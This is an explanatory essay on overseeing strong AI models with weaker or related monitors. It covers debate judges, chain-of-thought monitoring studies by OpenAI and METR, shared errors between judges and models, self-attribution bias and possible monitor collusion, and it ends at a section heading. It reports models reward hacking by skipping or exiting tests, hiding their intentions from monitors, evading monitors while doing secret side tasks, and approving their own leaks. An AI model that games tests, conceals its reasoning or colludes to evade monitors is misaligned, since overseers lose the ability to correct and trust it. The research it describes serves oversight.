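A judge should let the models settle the question only if the answers they agree on are right more often than its own verdicts would be. This favours collaboration when the judge is very weak. In a comparison of judges using GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution was ahead by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but behind by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger ones.

Jiang and colleagues argue that models will usually agree on the truth because a model's error rate is bounded by how well calibrated it is. The bound fails as printed because it compares a model's confidence in the right answer with whether the model chooses that answer, so a model that is certain of a wrong answer and chooses it counts as perfectly calibrated. The bound holds if it instead uses the model's confidence in the answer it chose, and that confidence is at least one half.

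The two models also need to be equally likely to change their answers. GPT-4o gave up its own answer in 86% of its recorded decisions, and in 36% it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Claude changed its answer about half as often, so the outcome depended mostly on Claude.

The judge does very little in disagreement resolution. GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which the models agreed. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, and argue that dishonest ones would defeat debate just as easily. But disagreement resolution seems more vulnerable to dishonesty. A dishonest model in a debate faces an opponent that earns reward by exposing it, whereas in disagreement resolution it only has to persuade the other model, and the judge will almost certainly accept the answer they agree on.

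## Weak monitors that read a strong model's reasoning

Debate helps a weak judge by giving it a strong critic. A developer can also help a weak monitor by letting it read the strong model's reasoning. If a model writes that it will skip the tests because the problem is too hard, a monitor can report this without being able to solve the problem. Experiments by OpenAI and METR suggest that access to reasoning can make up for a large capability gap, but only if the monitor is good enough to do the job and the model keeps writing its reasoning down.

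### GPT-4o monitors a stronger model in training

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to monitor a live training run of what was then OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model. The model had to add features to software, and it earned reward when its code passed a set of automatic tests. During training, it began to cheat in two ways that worked on nearly every problem: exiting before all the tests had run, and making the program skip them. GPT-4o was weaker at programming and had only a simple prompt telling it to look for this kind of cheating.

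The researchers scored the monitors by using a text search to find both cheats afterwards. In the table, precision is the share of a monitor's alarms that the search confirmed. This understates the monitors' accuracy because they also checked for other kinds of cheating. All three monitors received the model's actions and outputs.

| Monitor | Reasoning visible | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both cheats | Precision |
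|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

GPT-4o missed 40% of cheats without the reasoning and 5% with it. GPT-4o-mini caught far fewer cheats with the reasoning than GPT-4o did without it. But GPT-4o-mini often failed to give any verdict, and Baker and colleagues suspect that it struggled with the instructions and the long prompts rather than with recognising cheats. They used the first prompt they tried and trained neither monitor to detect cheating.

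These two cheats were also unusually easy to catch. The researchers themselves noticed the early exits at about the same time as the monitor. GPT-4o found rarer and more elaborate cheats too, but nobody knows what share it caught, because no text search could count them.

Applying Becker's rule requires each monitor's catch rate on both a stronger and a weaker model, but the results cover only one model. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o-mini on that model was 83 percentage points, and it could be that large on a weaker model only if GPT-4o-mini caught 17% of the cheats or fewer. If GPT-4o-mini caught more than that, and both models cheated equally often, assortative pairing would catch more cheats in total. But if GPT-4o-mini fails because it can't follow the instructions, it would probably fail on the weaker model too, so it would make little difference which model GPT-4o monitored.

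### How OpenAI measures monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended this work from two cheats to a broad set of tests. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. That ability depends on both the agent and the monitor. For example, a monitor that reads only English will learn nothing from an agent that reasons honestly in French.

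The main difficulty is knowing the right answer, because a researcher usually can't look inside a model to see why it did something. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test that get around this.

In an intervention test, researchers change something in the agent's input and see whether its behaviour changes. For example, they might add a note to a multiple-choice question saying that a Stanford professor chose D. If the agent then picks D much more often, the note must have influenced it, and the monitor has to detect that influence.

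A process test uses problems with only a few known routes to the answer. Experts list the theorems each route requires. An agent that gets a hard-to-guess answer right has almost certainly used one of these routes, and the monitor has to find evidence of that route.

In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts something the researchers can check directly. For example, the agent may get an impossible coding task, so it must have cheated if all the task's tests pass. Outcome-property tests come closest to what a developer wants from a monitor because they focus on harmful actions. The other kinds of monitor test are still useful because a well-behaved model may misbehave too rarely for anyone to measure how often a monitor would notice.

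The score multiplies a monitor's detection rate by the share of good work that it correctly passes:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of bad work and 99% of good work scores 0.98, however rare the bad work is. This matters when comparing agents, because some misbehave much more often than others. A score such as plain accuracy would mix differences in how often agents misbehave with differences in how well the monitor judges them.

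Process tests use only the detection rate, because an agent can take the right route and still get a wrong answer through an arithmetic error.

Intervention tests need a further adjustment, because an agent might have picked the hinted option without the hint. In an example from the paper, the agent picks that option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint therefore accounts for at least 60 of the 85 percentage points, or 71% of the answers that match it, and a monitor gets full marks for detection if it flags at least that share. This threshold is quite lenient. The agent in the example follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the answers that the hint caused and still get full marks.

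Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort as the monitor and found that agents were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned longer. The monitor did much better when it read only the reasoning than when it read only the actions and final answers, and it usually did best when it read all three.

GPT-5 Thinking was a strong monitor, so these results mostly show how much the reasoning reveals, not how much a weak monitor can extract from it. Every monitor was also an OpenAI model. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the results in favor of OpenAI's agents, whose reasoning might be more familiar to the monitors.

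### More thinking by the monitor

OpenAI had many different monitors check the same agent, GPT-5 Thinking, to see how much the choice of monitor matters. Its research summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reports that larger and more capable models were generally better monitors, and that monitors that could reason did better when they thought for longer.

OpenAI then varied what a smaller monitor, o4-mini, could read. Extra thinking improved its verdicts faster when it could see the agent's reasoning. The summary plots both trends but doesn't quantify the difference. Suppose, with invented scores, that ten times as much thinking raises a weak monitor from 0.50 to 0.55 if it sees only actions, and from 0.65 to 0.80 if it also sees the reasoning. The gain is then three times as large with the reasoning for the same extra computing power. Because access to the reasoning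 makes extra thinking more useful, a developer should give a weak monitor that access before giving it more time to think.

There is a plausible reason for this. A list of actions may be consistent with both an honest mistake and a deliberate one, and then more thinking won't help the monitor tell which it was. The model's reasoning often contains the missing evidence, but it can be long and disorganised, so a monitor with more time can find more of that evidence.

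A small monitor can use a lot of computing power if it reasons at length. *The Agent Knew* (2026) tested a reasoning monitor, run on the fairly small Qwen3.8-27B, that checked each action an agent took. Even in the most efficient arrangement, the monitor used 4 to 8 times as much computing power as the agent's turn. For agents with a mixture-of-experts design, which use only part of their network for each word, it used 41 to 64 times as much. A developer choosing between a weak monitor that reasons at length and a strong one that answers quickly should therefore compare the total computing power they use, not their size.

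### A smaller model that thinks for longer

A developer can also make monitoring easier by using a smaller model to do the work. A larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so more of its thinking can happen inside the network, where the monitor can't read it. A smaller model may be able to reach the same answer by writing out more steps.

OpenAI tested this by training a family of models whose compute before reinforcement learning varied by a factor of about 100. It gave each model the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding, then ran it at many levels of reasoning effort. Small models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor than large models that thought briefly and solved about as many problems.

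OpenAI calls the downsides of this switch a monitorability tax. One of them is the extra computing power it takes. In an invented example, a large model uses 10 units of computing power per word and writes 2,000 words, while a small model uses 1 unit per word but needs 40,000 words to do equally well. The small model uses twice as much computing power in total, and the monitor has twenty times as much reasoning to read.

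The rest of the tax is a small loss of capability. The developer could have used the additional computing power to let the large model think for longer and solve slightly more problems. OpenAI's comparison leaves out the time users spend waiting for an answer.

The monitor's chances can therefore improve without the monitor becoming more capable. If the capability gap means the difference in how many problems the two models solve, the switch hardly changes it. But the switch does narrow the gap in model size, and it puts more of the work in text that the monitor can read. So two pairs with the same capability gap can differ in how well the monitor does.

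OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was a noticeable outlier. OpenAI also measured capability on the kinds of task it had trained the models to do. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Monitoring Monitorability* says only that a smaller model thinking for longer "can yield" higher monitorability.

Asking the agent about its work is an option that takes less compute. After the agent had answered, OpenAI asked it follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and gave the monitor the reasoning the agent wrote before replying. This generally helped the monitor, particularly when the agent had reasoned little the first time. Showing the monitor only the replies helped less, so the agents revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies. A developer could save these questions for doubtful cases. OpenAI describes the results as preliminary.

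### METR's pairs of agents and monitors

OpenAI's comparison of monitors used a single agent. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, varied both the agent and the monitor in an evaluation published in January 2026. It gave agents a main task, such as looking up election results or completing a machine-learning exercise, and a secret side task to do at the same time without alerting the monitor. The monitor knew only about the main task. It read a record of the agent's work and estimated the probability that the agent was doing something else.

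METR used six main tasks and nine side tasks. It set each monitor's alarm threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on runs with no side task. Its main measure was the share of runs in which the agent completed the side task without triggering the monitor's alarm. It ranked models by time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

When monitors could not see the agents' reasoning, monitors with longer time horizons caught more, and agents with longer time horizons evaded detection more often. The ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's seemed to predict how often an agent would succeed unnoticed. METR had less data on cases where monitors could read the agents' reasoning, and describes the pattern in those cases as more complicated.

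METR also calculated how often monitors caught two of the agents when they completed the side task, averaged over the monitors.

| Agent | Reasoning hidden | Reasoning visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

In these corrected figures from July 2026, the benefit of reading GPT-5's reasoning is about half as large as METR first reported. Claude's reasoning may have helped less because the monitors saw only summaries of it, or because they already often caught Claude without it. At OpenAI's request, only OpenAI's own models read GPT-5's reasoning.

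The benefit is also smaller than in the OpenAI training run. Access to reasoning cut misses by nearly 60% for METR's monitors on GPT-5, compared with almost 90% for GPT-4o on the coding cheats. One likely reason is that METR's average includes some very weak monitors.

### A minimum standard or a maximum gap

METR's results seem to show that a monitor's performance depends on how far the agent is ahead of it. A rival hypothesis is that a monitor has to pass some absolute threshold. It must be able to follow a long record, apply its instructions, and account for the possibility that the record is misleading. Past that threshold, the agent's lead might not matter much. *When does debate help a weak judge?* proposed a similar threshold for judges.

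The hypotheses make different predictions about two pairings: a monitor with a 10-minute time horizon reading an agent with a 20-minute horizon, and a monitor with a 60-minute horizon reading an agent with a 120-minute horizon. Each agent's horizon is twice its monitor's, so if only the gap matters, both monitors should do equally well. If the threshold is 30 minutes, the second monitor should succeed and the first should fail. The hypotheses also make different predictions when one monitor reads two agents of different strengths. Under a pure threshold, it should do equally well on both, but if the gap matters, it should do worse on the stronger agent.

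Baker and colleagues' results can't show which hypothesis is right. GPT-4o-mini was less capable than GPT-4o and also further behind the agent, so both hypotheses predict that it would do worse.

METR's results count against a pure threshold, since stronger agents got more past the monitors. Some of this may only reflect that stronger agents succeeded more often at the side tasks, because METR's main measure includes that success. The correlation between misses and the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's is weaker evidence, because a higher ratio would go with more misses even if only the monitor's level mattered. METR's *February 2026 progress report* presents the result as one about relative strength, but METR doesn't report how well the ratio predicts misses among monitors of the same level. METR plots pairs with similar time horizons, which would help to separate the hypotheses,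 but draws no conclusion from them.

There is also evidence that monitors need a minimum level of capability, although some of it reflects mundane practical limits. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the weakest monitors, could not fit 23% of the records into its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. METR scored each of these as no suspicion. Most such failures involved records that included the agent's reasoning, so access to reasoning increased the number of records the weakest monitors could not read. GPT-4o-mini's missing verdicts in the OpenAI experiment were a similar problem.

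Software around the monitor can lower this kind of threshold, for example by splitting a long record into parts. Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* that a better setup for reading agents' records let weaker monitors oversee stronger agents.

A lack of judgement is harder to fix. METR's monitors often noticed the unrelated behaviour but did not find it suspicious enough to flag. In the two missed cheats that Baker and colleagues print, GPT-4o also recognised what the model had done and then excused it. Stricter instructions might help but would probably also produce more false alarms.

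The evidence best fits a combination of the two hypotheses. A monitor needs some minimum ability, and above that minimum, extra capability still helps, particularly when the agent's reasoning is hidden. A monitor better than GPT-4o could have raised the detection rate on the coding cheats by at most 5 percentage points with the reasoning visible, but by up to 40 without it. A developer with a strong monitor and an adequate one should therefore consider using the strong monitor on the model whose reasoning is missing or hard to read, which may not be its most capable model.

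METR has too little data to locate the minimum. About six runs determined each alarm threshold, and some of the confidence intervals were around 50 percentage points wide. Nobody had trained the agents to conceal their side tasks, and most of the agents behaved quite suspiciously. Weak monitors may therefore look better in this evaluation than they would against an agent that hid its side task well.

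### When the strong model writes less down

A monitor can't read reasoning that the agent hasn't written, and developers can cause this problem by how they train the agent. When Baker and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that satisfied the monitor, it eventually learned to keep its intentions out of the reasoning and went on cheating. They recommend against putting strong pressure of this kind on the chain of thought, even if the resulting model is less capable or more expensive.

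Ordinary reinforcement learning seemed safer at first. Guan and colleagues tracked two of OpenAI's large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and found no material loss of monitorability, but warned that two runs were not much evidence. Less than a year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

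OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the two models on an updated version of the same tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor for both. The monitor did worse on Astra at most lengths of reasoning, both when it read only the reasoning and when it read everything. It did better on Astra when it read only actions and answers, though OpenAI attributes some of that improvement to flaws in the tests.

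OpenAI's explanation for this pattern is that Astra tends to write shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none, and often leaves out the evidence the monitor needs. A stronger monitor could make better use of the reasoning Astra does write, but it could not recover the missing evidence. Neither a threshold nor a capability gap explains the pattern well. The monitor was the same for both models and far more capable than GPT-4o, so it is very unlikely to have been below the minimum. If Astra's work were simply too difficult for the monitor to follow, we would expect the monitor to do worse on Astra's actions as well.

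Astra was still easier to monitor when it wrote longer reasoning. The difference between the models narrowed, and in several of the tests it largely disappeared. In two others, one about destructive actions and one about patients' opinions of their own illness, Astra remained harder to monitor than Sol even when its reasoning was as long.

Astra is also better at controlling its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about the style or content of their reasoning and measured how often they complied. In reasoning of between 750 and 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can do this on request might also be able to hide its intentions from a monitor, and Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely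 from such adversarial tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) tested whether editing models' written steps changed their answers. On problems that needed at least four steps in sequence, which none of the models could solve without writing, larger models followed the edited steps more consistently. This supports monitoring the reasoning of stronger models, but the largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters. The paper also predicts that models will rely less on their written steps once they can solve a problem without them, and Astra can apparently do that with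 many more problems than its predecessors.

Future designs could make reasoning harder to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' concern about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before producing a word. They worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but does not yet know what did.

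If later models show similar declines, OpenAI expects that it would soon be much less confident that its current monitors could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activations instead. Developers that still relied on written records would have to judge more from actions alone, and the monitor's capability would matter more again. When GPT-4o monitored only actions, it missed 40% of cases even for two simple cheats.

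## Strong monitors that make the same mistakes as the models they check

When a model's reasoning leaves out the evidence a monitor needs, the monitor has to judge the work directly, so a developer may want a monitor as strong as the model. The easiest one to get is a second copy of the model or a closely related model from the same company. Such a monitor may follow everything it reads and still miss the errors because it has learned the same falsehoods.

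Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and gets 90% of them right. A monitor with the same accuracy answers each question itself and raises an alarm when the two answers differ. If the two models err independently, the monitor catches 90% of the model's errors. If they err on the same questions, they always agree and the monitor catches none. The monitor is 90% accurate in both cases, so measuring its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

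### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so raw agreement makes them look more alike than they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, short for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement":

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

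Chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. For questions with k options and models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, it is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

The first term covers questions both models get right, and the second covers those where both happen to pick the same wrong option. If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, chance agreement is 65.3%. Their CAPA then depends on where the errors fall:

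| Errors of the two models | Same answer given | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions, same wrong options | 100% | 1 |
| Same questions, different wrong options | 80% | 0.42 |
| Different questions | 60% | −0.15 |

An older measure, error consistency, would give the middle row a 1 because it counts only whether each model was right. CAPA is more useful for oversight, since a monitor that reaches a different wrong answer may still flag the model's answer.

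The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option, with a₁ and a₂ as the average probabilities given to the right one. Under this version, two identical models that always give the right option 70% and the other three 10% each have a CAPA of 0. Confident models can therefore look more alike than hesitant ones. Goel and colleagues report that their main trends also appear with other measures of similarity, which makes it less likely that confidence explains those trends.

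### Judges that mark shared errors as correct

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers 14 subjects. The judges marked each answer as right or wrong without an answer key. The models also answered the same questions as multiple choice, and the researchers used those answers to calculate an accuracy and a CAPA for each judge-model pair.

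As a judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The judge overestimated both models, but it overestimated Qwen2.5-7B by so much more that it ranked the two in the wrong order.

Across all nine judges, the average correlation between a model's marks and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because better models deserve higher marks and are also more similar to good judges. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine. It was lowest for Llama-3.3-70B and highest for three judges with between 8 and 27 billion parameters.

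The judge had only its own knowledge to go on, so it would tend to accept any answer it believed. Even with no preference for similar models, it would overrate a model that shared its false beliefs. The overrating therefore need not be favouritism, though Goel and colleagues compare it to recruiters preferring candidates like themselves.

Choosing a monitor from another company may help less as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and measured how similar each was to models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions did not seem to explain the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, 2025) also reports highly correlated errors among larger and more accurate models, even when their architectures and providers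 differed.

If this is still true of current models, assortative pairing has a drawback that Ray's model leaves out, because the strongest monitor and the strongest model may share more errors than any other equally matched pair. However, Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, so the trend doesn't show whether a weaker monitor would share fewer of the strongest model's errors.

### Checking oneself, a relative or a stranger

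*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a checker's relationship to the solver matters. The study used 37 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. Models checked their own solutions, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families.

Lu and colleagues score each solver-checker pair by its verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's accuracy. This gain estimates how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. If a solver is right 60% of the time and its checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, 87% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 27 points. If the checker instead accepts half of the wrong answers, the gain is only 13 points.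 A checker can be accurate and still provide no gain. For example, if a solver is right 90% of the time, a checker that accepts every answer is 90% accurate but has a gain of zero.

Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked other models in their family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Training the Qwen models to reason widened this difference, making them much better at solving problems and better at checking other families, but worse at checking their own work.

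There is a less worrying explanation for part of this. The newer Qwen3 and DeepSeek models already used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has corrected the errors it can find before it answers will find few more in a second check, even if it is no worse than older models at detecting its own errors.

The averages also don't separate the effect of a solver's family from the effect of its strength. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong solver, while its average across other families includes many weaker ones. Zhou and colleagues found that weak solvers' errors are easier to catch, so a strong checker would probably look better at checking other families than at checking itself even if family made no difference. Lu and colleagues found that checkers accepted more wrong answers from solvers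 whose solutions resembled their own, but strong solvers are likely to write solutions that resemble a strong checker's, so solver strength could also explain this result. Goel and colleagues' result is more convincing because it controls for the accuracy of the model under review.

Zhou and colleagues' experiment also suggests how checkers miss errors they share with the solver. Checkers tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the one they were checking. On hard problems, the checker's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of the cases where it wrongly rejected a correct answer. The same habit would lead a checker to accept a wrong answer whenever its own mistake matched the solver's.

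A stronger checker did not always help. GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B shrank on the hardest problems and on the easiest, where both recognised correct answers. On hard verbal reasoning problems, the checkers did worse than random guessing. Shared false beliefs could explain this, because a checker with the same false beliefs as the solver would approve its wrong answers and reject right ones, while a checker that simply didn't know would score at chance.

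### When a model reviews what it has just done

A model may also judge its own work leniently even when it is able to recognize the fault. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, showed models the same action in two ways. In one, the model took the action and rated it later in the same conversation. In the other, the action appeared in a new conversation as something the user had supplied.

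When models rated their own software patches in a new conversation, their ratings almost perfectly separated patches that passed the tests from those that failed, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single turn. It fell because the ratings rose more for bad patches than for good ones. In another test, some models had followed malicious instructions hidden in the code they were editing. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve the resulting patch when it reviewed the work in the same conversation.

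Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 when it had just leaked the documents itself. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably help.

Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect. The bias came mainly from the structure of the conversation, and was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. A developer could easily miss this bias by testing a monitor on a fixed set of other models' actions and then using it to review its own actions. Khullar and colleagues think the cause probably differs from that of deliberate collusion, although the effect on the monitor's ratings is similar.

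Starting a new conversation is an easy remedy for this form of leniency, though it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. The AUC of 0.99 also shows that a copy of a model can be an excellent monitor on some tasks. That seems to conflict with the small gains from self-checking in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but the two results are hard to compare because the AUC measures whether bad patches get lower ratings than good ones, while verifier gain depends on a yes-or-no verdict.

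### When a different family is enough

If a copy shares too many of the model's mistakes, the developer can look for a monitor that is different, one that is stronger, or both. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested which matters more, using seven small models from five families. The checker writes nothing. It reads the answer and calculates how probable it would have found each token. Its surprise at an answer with T tokens is

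exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ),

where pₜ is the probability it gave to token t. If it gave both tokens of a two-token answer a probability of 0.5, its surprise is 2. If it gave the second token only 0.005, its surprise is 20. High surprise is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the checker's surprise predicted errors with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with about 0.60 for the answering model's own uncertainty. A model's own uncertainty doesn't reveal the errors it makes confidently, but a second model may not share that confidence.

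Gorbett and Jana compared these AUCs with the capability gap, measured as the checker's lead in accuracy over the answering model. On MMLU they found almost no relationship (ρ = +0.12, p = 0.71). Checkers with a lead of 6 points did as well as those with a lead of 47. The best results came from pairs of models of about the same size but from different families. When Qwen-7B read OLMo-7B's answers, the AUC was 0.90, although Qwen was only about 15 points more accurate.

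A stronger checker did help on TriviaQA, where models answer factual questions in their own words (ρ = +0.63, p = 0.03). The average AUC was 0.78 for pairs with a large gap between checker and model, and 0.59 for pairs with a small one. One pair with a one-point gap had an AUC of 0.42, which is worse than chance.

The type of error may explain the difference. On a multiple-choice question, a model often goes wrong by confidently choosing a plausible wrong option. Another model with different training may not favor that option, and it needs only enough knowledge to prefer another of the four. On an open question about an obscure fact, the model may go wrong because it never learned the answer. A checker of the same size probably hasn't learned it either, so it could find a correct answer as unlikely as a wrong one. A larger checker is more likely to know the fact.

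Lu and colleagues also found that checking was most useful for mathematics and logic puzzles, where a checker can often confirm a solution without being able to find it. For example, a completed Sudoku grid is easy to check by going through its rows, columns and boxes. On tests of specialist knowledge, checking an answer took much the same knowledge as producing it.

The difference between MMLU and TriviaQA is less certain than the two correlations suggest. Their p-values imply about 12 pairs on each test. With so few pairs, a 95% confidence interval around the MMLU correlation would run from roughly −0.5 to +0.65, which includes the TriviaQA result. On grade-school arithmetic problems, Gorbett and Jana found no significant trend (ρ = −0.22, p = 0.43).

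A checker from the same family sometimes did better than one from a different family. When a small Llama model answered TriviaQA questions without a supporting text, a larger Llama detected its errors with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.74 for Qwen-7B. The larger Llama was the more accurate checker. It may also have been less affected by wording, since this method can penalise a correct answer just because the checker would have phrased it differently.

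Measuring surprise takes little compute but leaves much of a checker's ability unused. On the arithmetic problems, surprise had an average AUC of 0.62. Having the checker write its own answer and compare it with the model's raised this to 0.90. A developer that has the extra computing power should probably do that before paying for a stronger checker.

### What a weaker model can add

None of Gorbett and Jana's checkers was less accurate than the model it checked, so their results don't show whether a different but weaker monitor would work. Some evidence comes from training, where Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2023 that large models fine-tuned on labels from smaller models could outperform those smaller models. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation and explained that the labels drew out knowledge the larger model already had.

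Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of small open models on 15 language tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the students' average accuracy by 7.4 points from 75.1%. Students gained more on tasks where their errors differed more from the supervisor's (r = −0.85 between similarity and gain). This correlation weakened to −0.35 but remained significant when Goel and colleagues controlled for differences in accuracy.

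They also trained each student on the correct answers, to see the best it could do with its own abilities. On questions that this version got wrong but the supervisor got right, students trained on the supervisor's labels were right 42.2% of the time. These students had therefore learned something from the smaller supervisor's labels that training on the correct answers had not given them.

The word "weak" is slightly misleading here, because the supervisors were smaller but had already been trained on each task, and were on average 4.1 points more accurate than the students at the start. A small specialist can evidently correct a larger generalist, which is encouraging for developers that want to train small monitors for one kind of fault. The result doesn't show that a monitor can supervise a model that is better than it at everything. The experiment also measured what students learned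 from many labels, whereas a monitor has to be right about each action it checks.

### When difference cannot make up for weakness

A judge that is less accurate than the models it evaluates can rank a worse model above a better one. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this happens with yes-or-no questions when both models answer correctly every question that the judge does. Suppose a judge is right on 84% of questions and scores other models by how often they agree with it. A model that is right on those questions and another 6% has an accuracy of 90%. It agrees with the judge on the 84% that both get right and the 10% that both get wrong, so it scores 94%. A model that is right on the same 84% and another 11% has an accuracy of 95% but scores only 89%, because it shares fewer of the judge's mistakes.

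A developer can correct such a judge by having people label a small sample of answers, measuring how far off the judge's scores are, and adjusting the rest. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the best correction needs 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as using people alone, where ρ is now the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model, so if people alone would need 1,000 labels, using the judge would still require at least 500. In their experiments, the savings exceeded half only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

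The same formula shows how much it matters whether the judge shares the model's errors. The table gives the share of human labels that each judge would save, continuing the invented example of a model that is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions.

| Overlap between errors | Judge right 84% of the time | Judge right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 0.7% | 68% |
| Independent | 24% | 73% |
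| None | 32% | 74% |

The weaker judge saves a third of the labels if its mistakes don't overlap with the model's, but is almost useless if they overlap heavily. Overlap hardly affects the stronger judge, which saves more labels with the worst possible overlap than the weaker judge does with none.

The weaker judge is also at a disadvantage when the goal is to catch errors rather than save labels, because it raises more false alarms. If it shares none of the model's errors and flags every disagreement, it catches all of them, but it also flags every question it gets wrong itself. In 100 answers, it raises 10 correct alarms and 16 false ones. If the stronger judge also shared no errors with the model, it would raise 10 correct alarms and 3 false ones. Someone then has to work out which alarms are real, and they may have no reliable way to do so on work that people can't judge unaided.

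For a developer's weaker models, a much stronger monitor from the same family may therefore be good enough. The developer's strongest model is harder to monitor because there may be no clearly better model to check it. The developer then has to choose between monitors of roughly equal ability, and this is when avoiding shared errors helps most. A model from another company is a sensible first candidate, but the best models increasingly make the same mistakes. The developer should therefore test how often the candidate misses errors in a sample of the monitored model's work where the right answers are known.

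## Strong monitors that may share the model's aims

A developer can find out which errors a monitor misses by testing it on work with known answers, as long as the monitor reports everything it finds. But a monitor could also notice a fault and deliberately not report it. If a model is misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developer would not accept, an equally capable monitor may share those aims and knowingly approve the model's bad actions. A much weaker monitor may be unable to scheme in this way, but it may also be unable to understand what it reads, so the developer has to choose between a more capable monitor and a more trustworthy one.

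Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong monitor catches 80% of a misaligned model's bad acts if it is honest and none if it colludes. A weak but trusted monitor catches 40%. Let p be the chance that the strong monitor colludes, given that the model it monitors is misaligned. The strong monitor then catches 0.8(1 − p) of bad acts on average, which is more than the weak one catches if

p < 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 50%.

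If the monitored model improves and the weak monitor's catch rate falls to 10%, the break-even probability of collusion rises to 87.5%. The strong monitor is then the better choice even if it probably colludes, but only because the weak monitor catches so little. At the break-even point, both monitors miss 90% of bad acts.

### Why the probability has to be conditional

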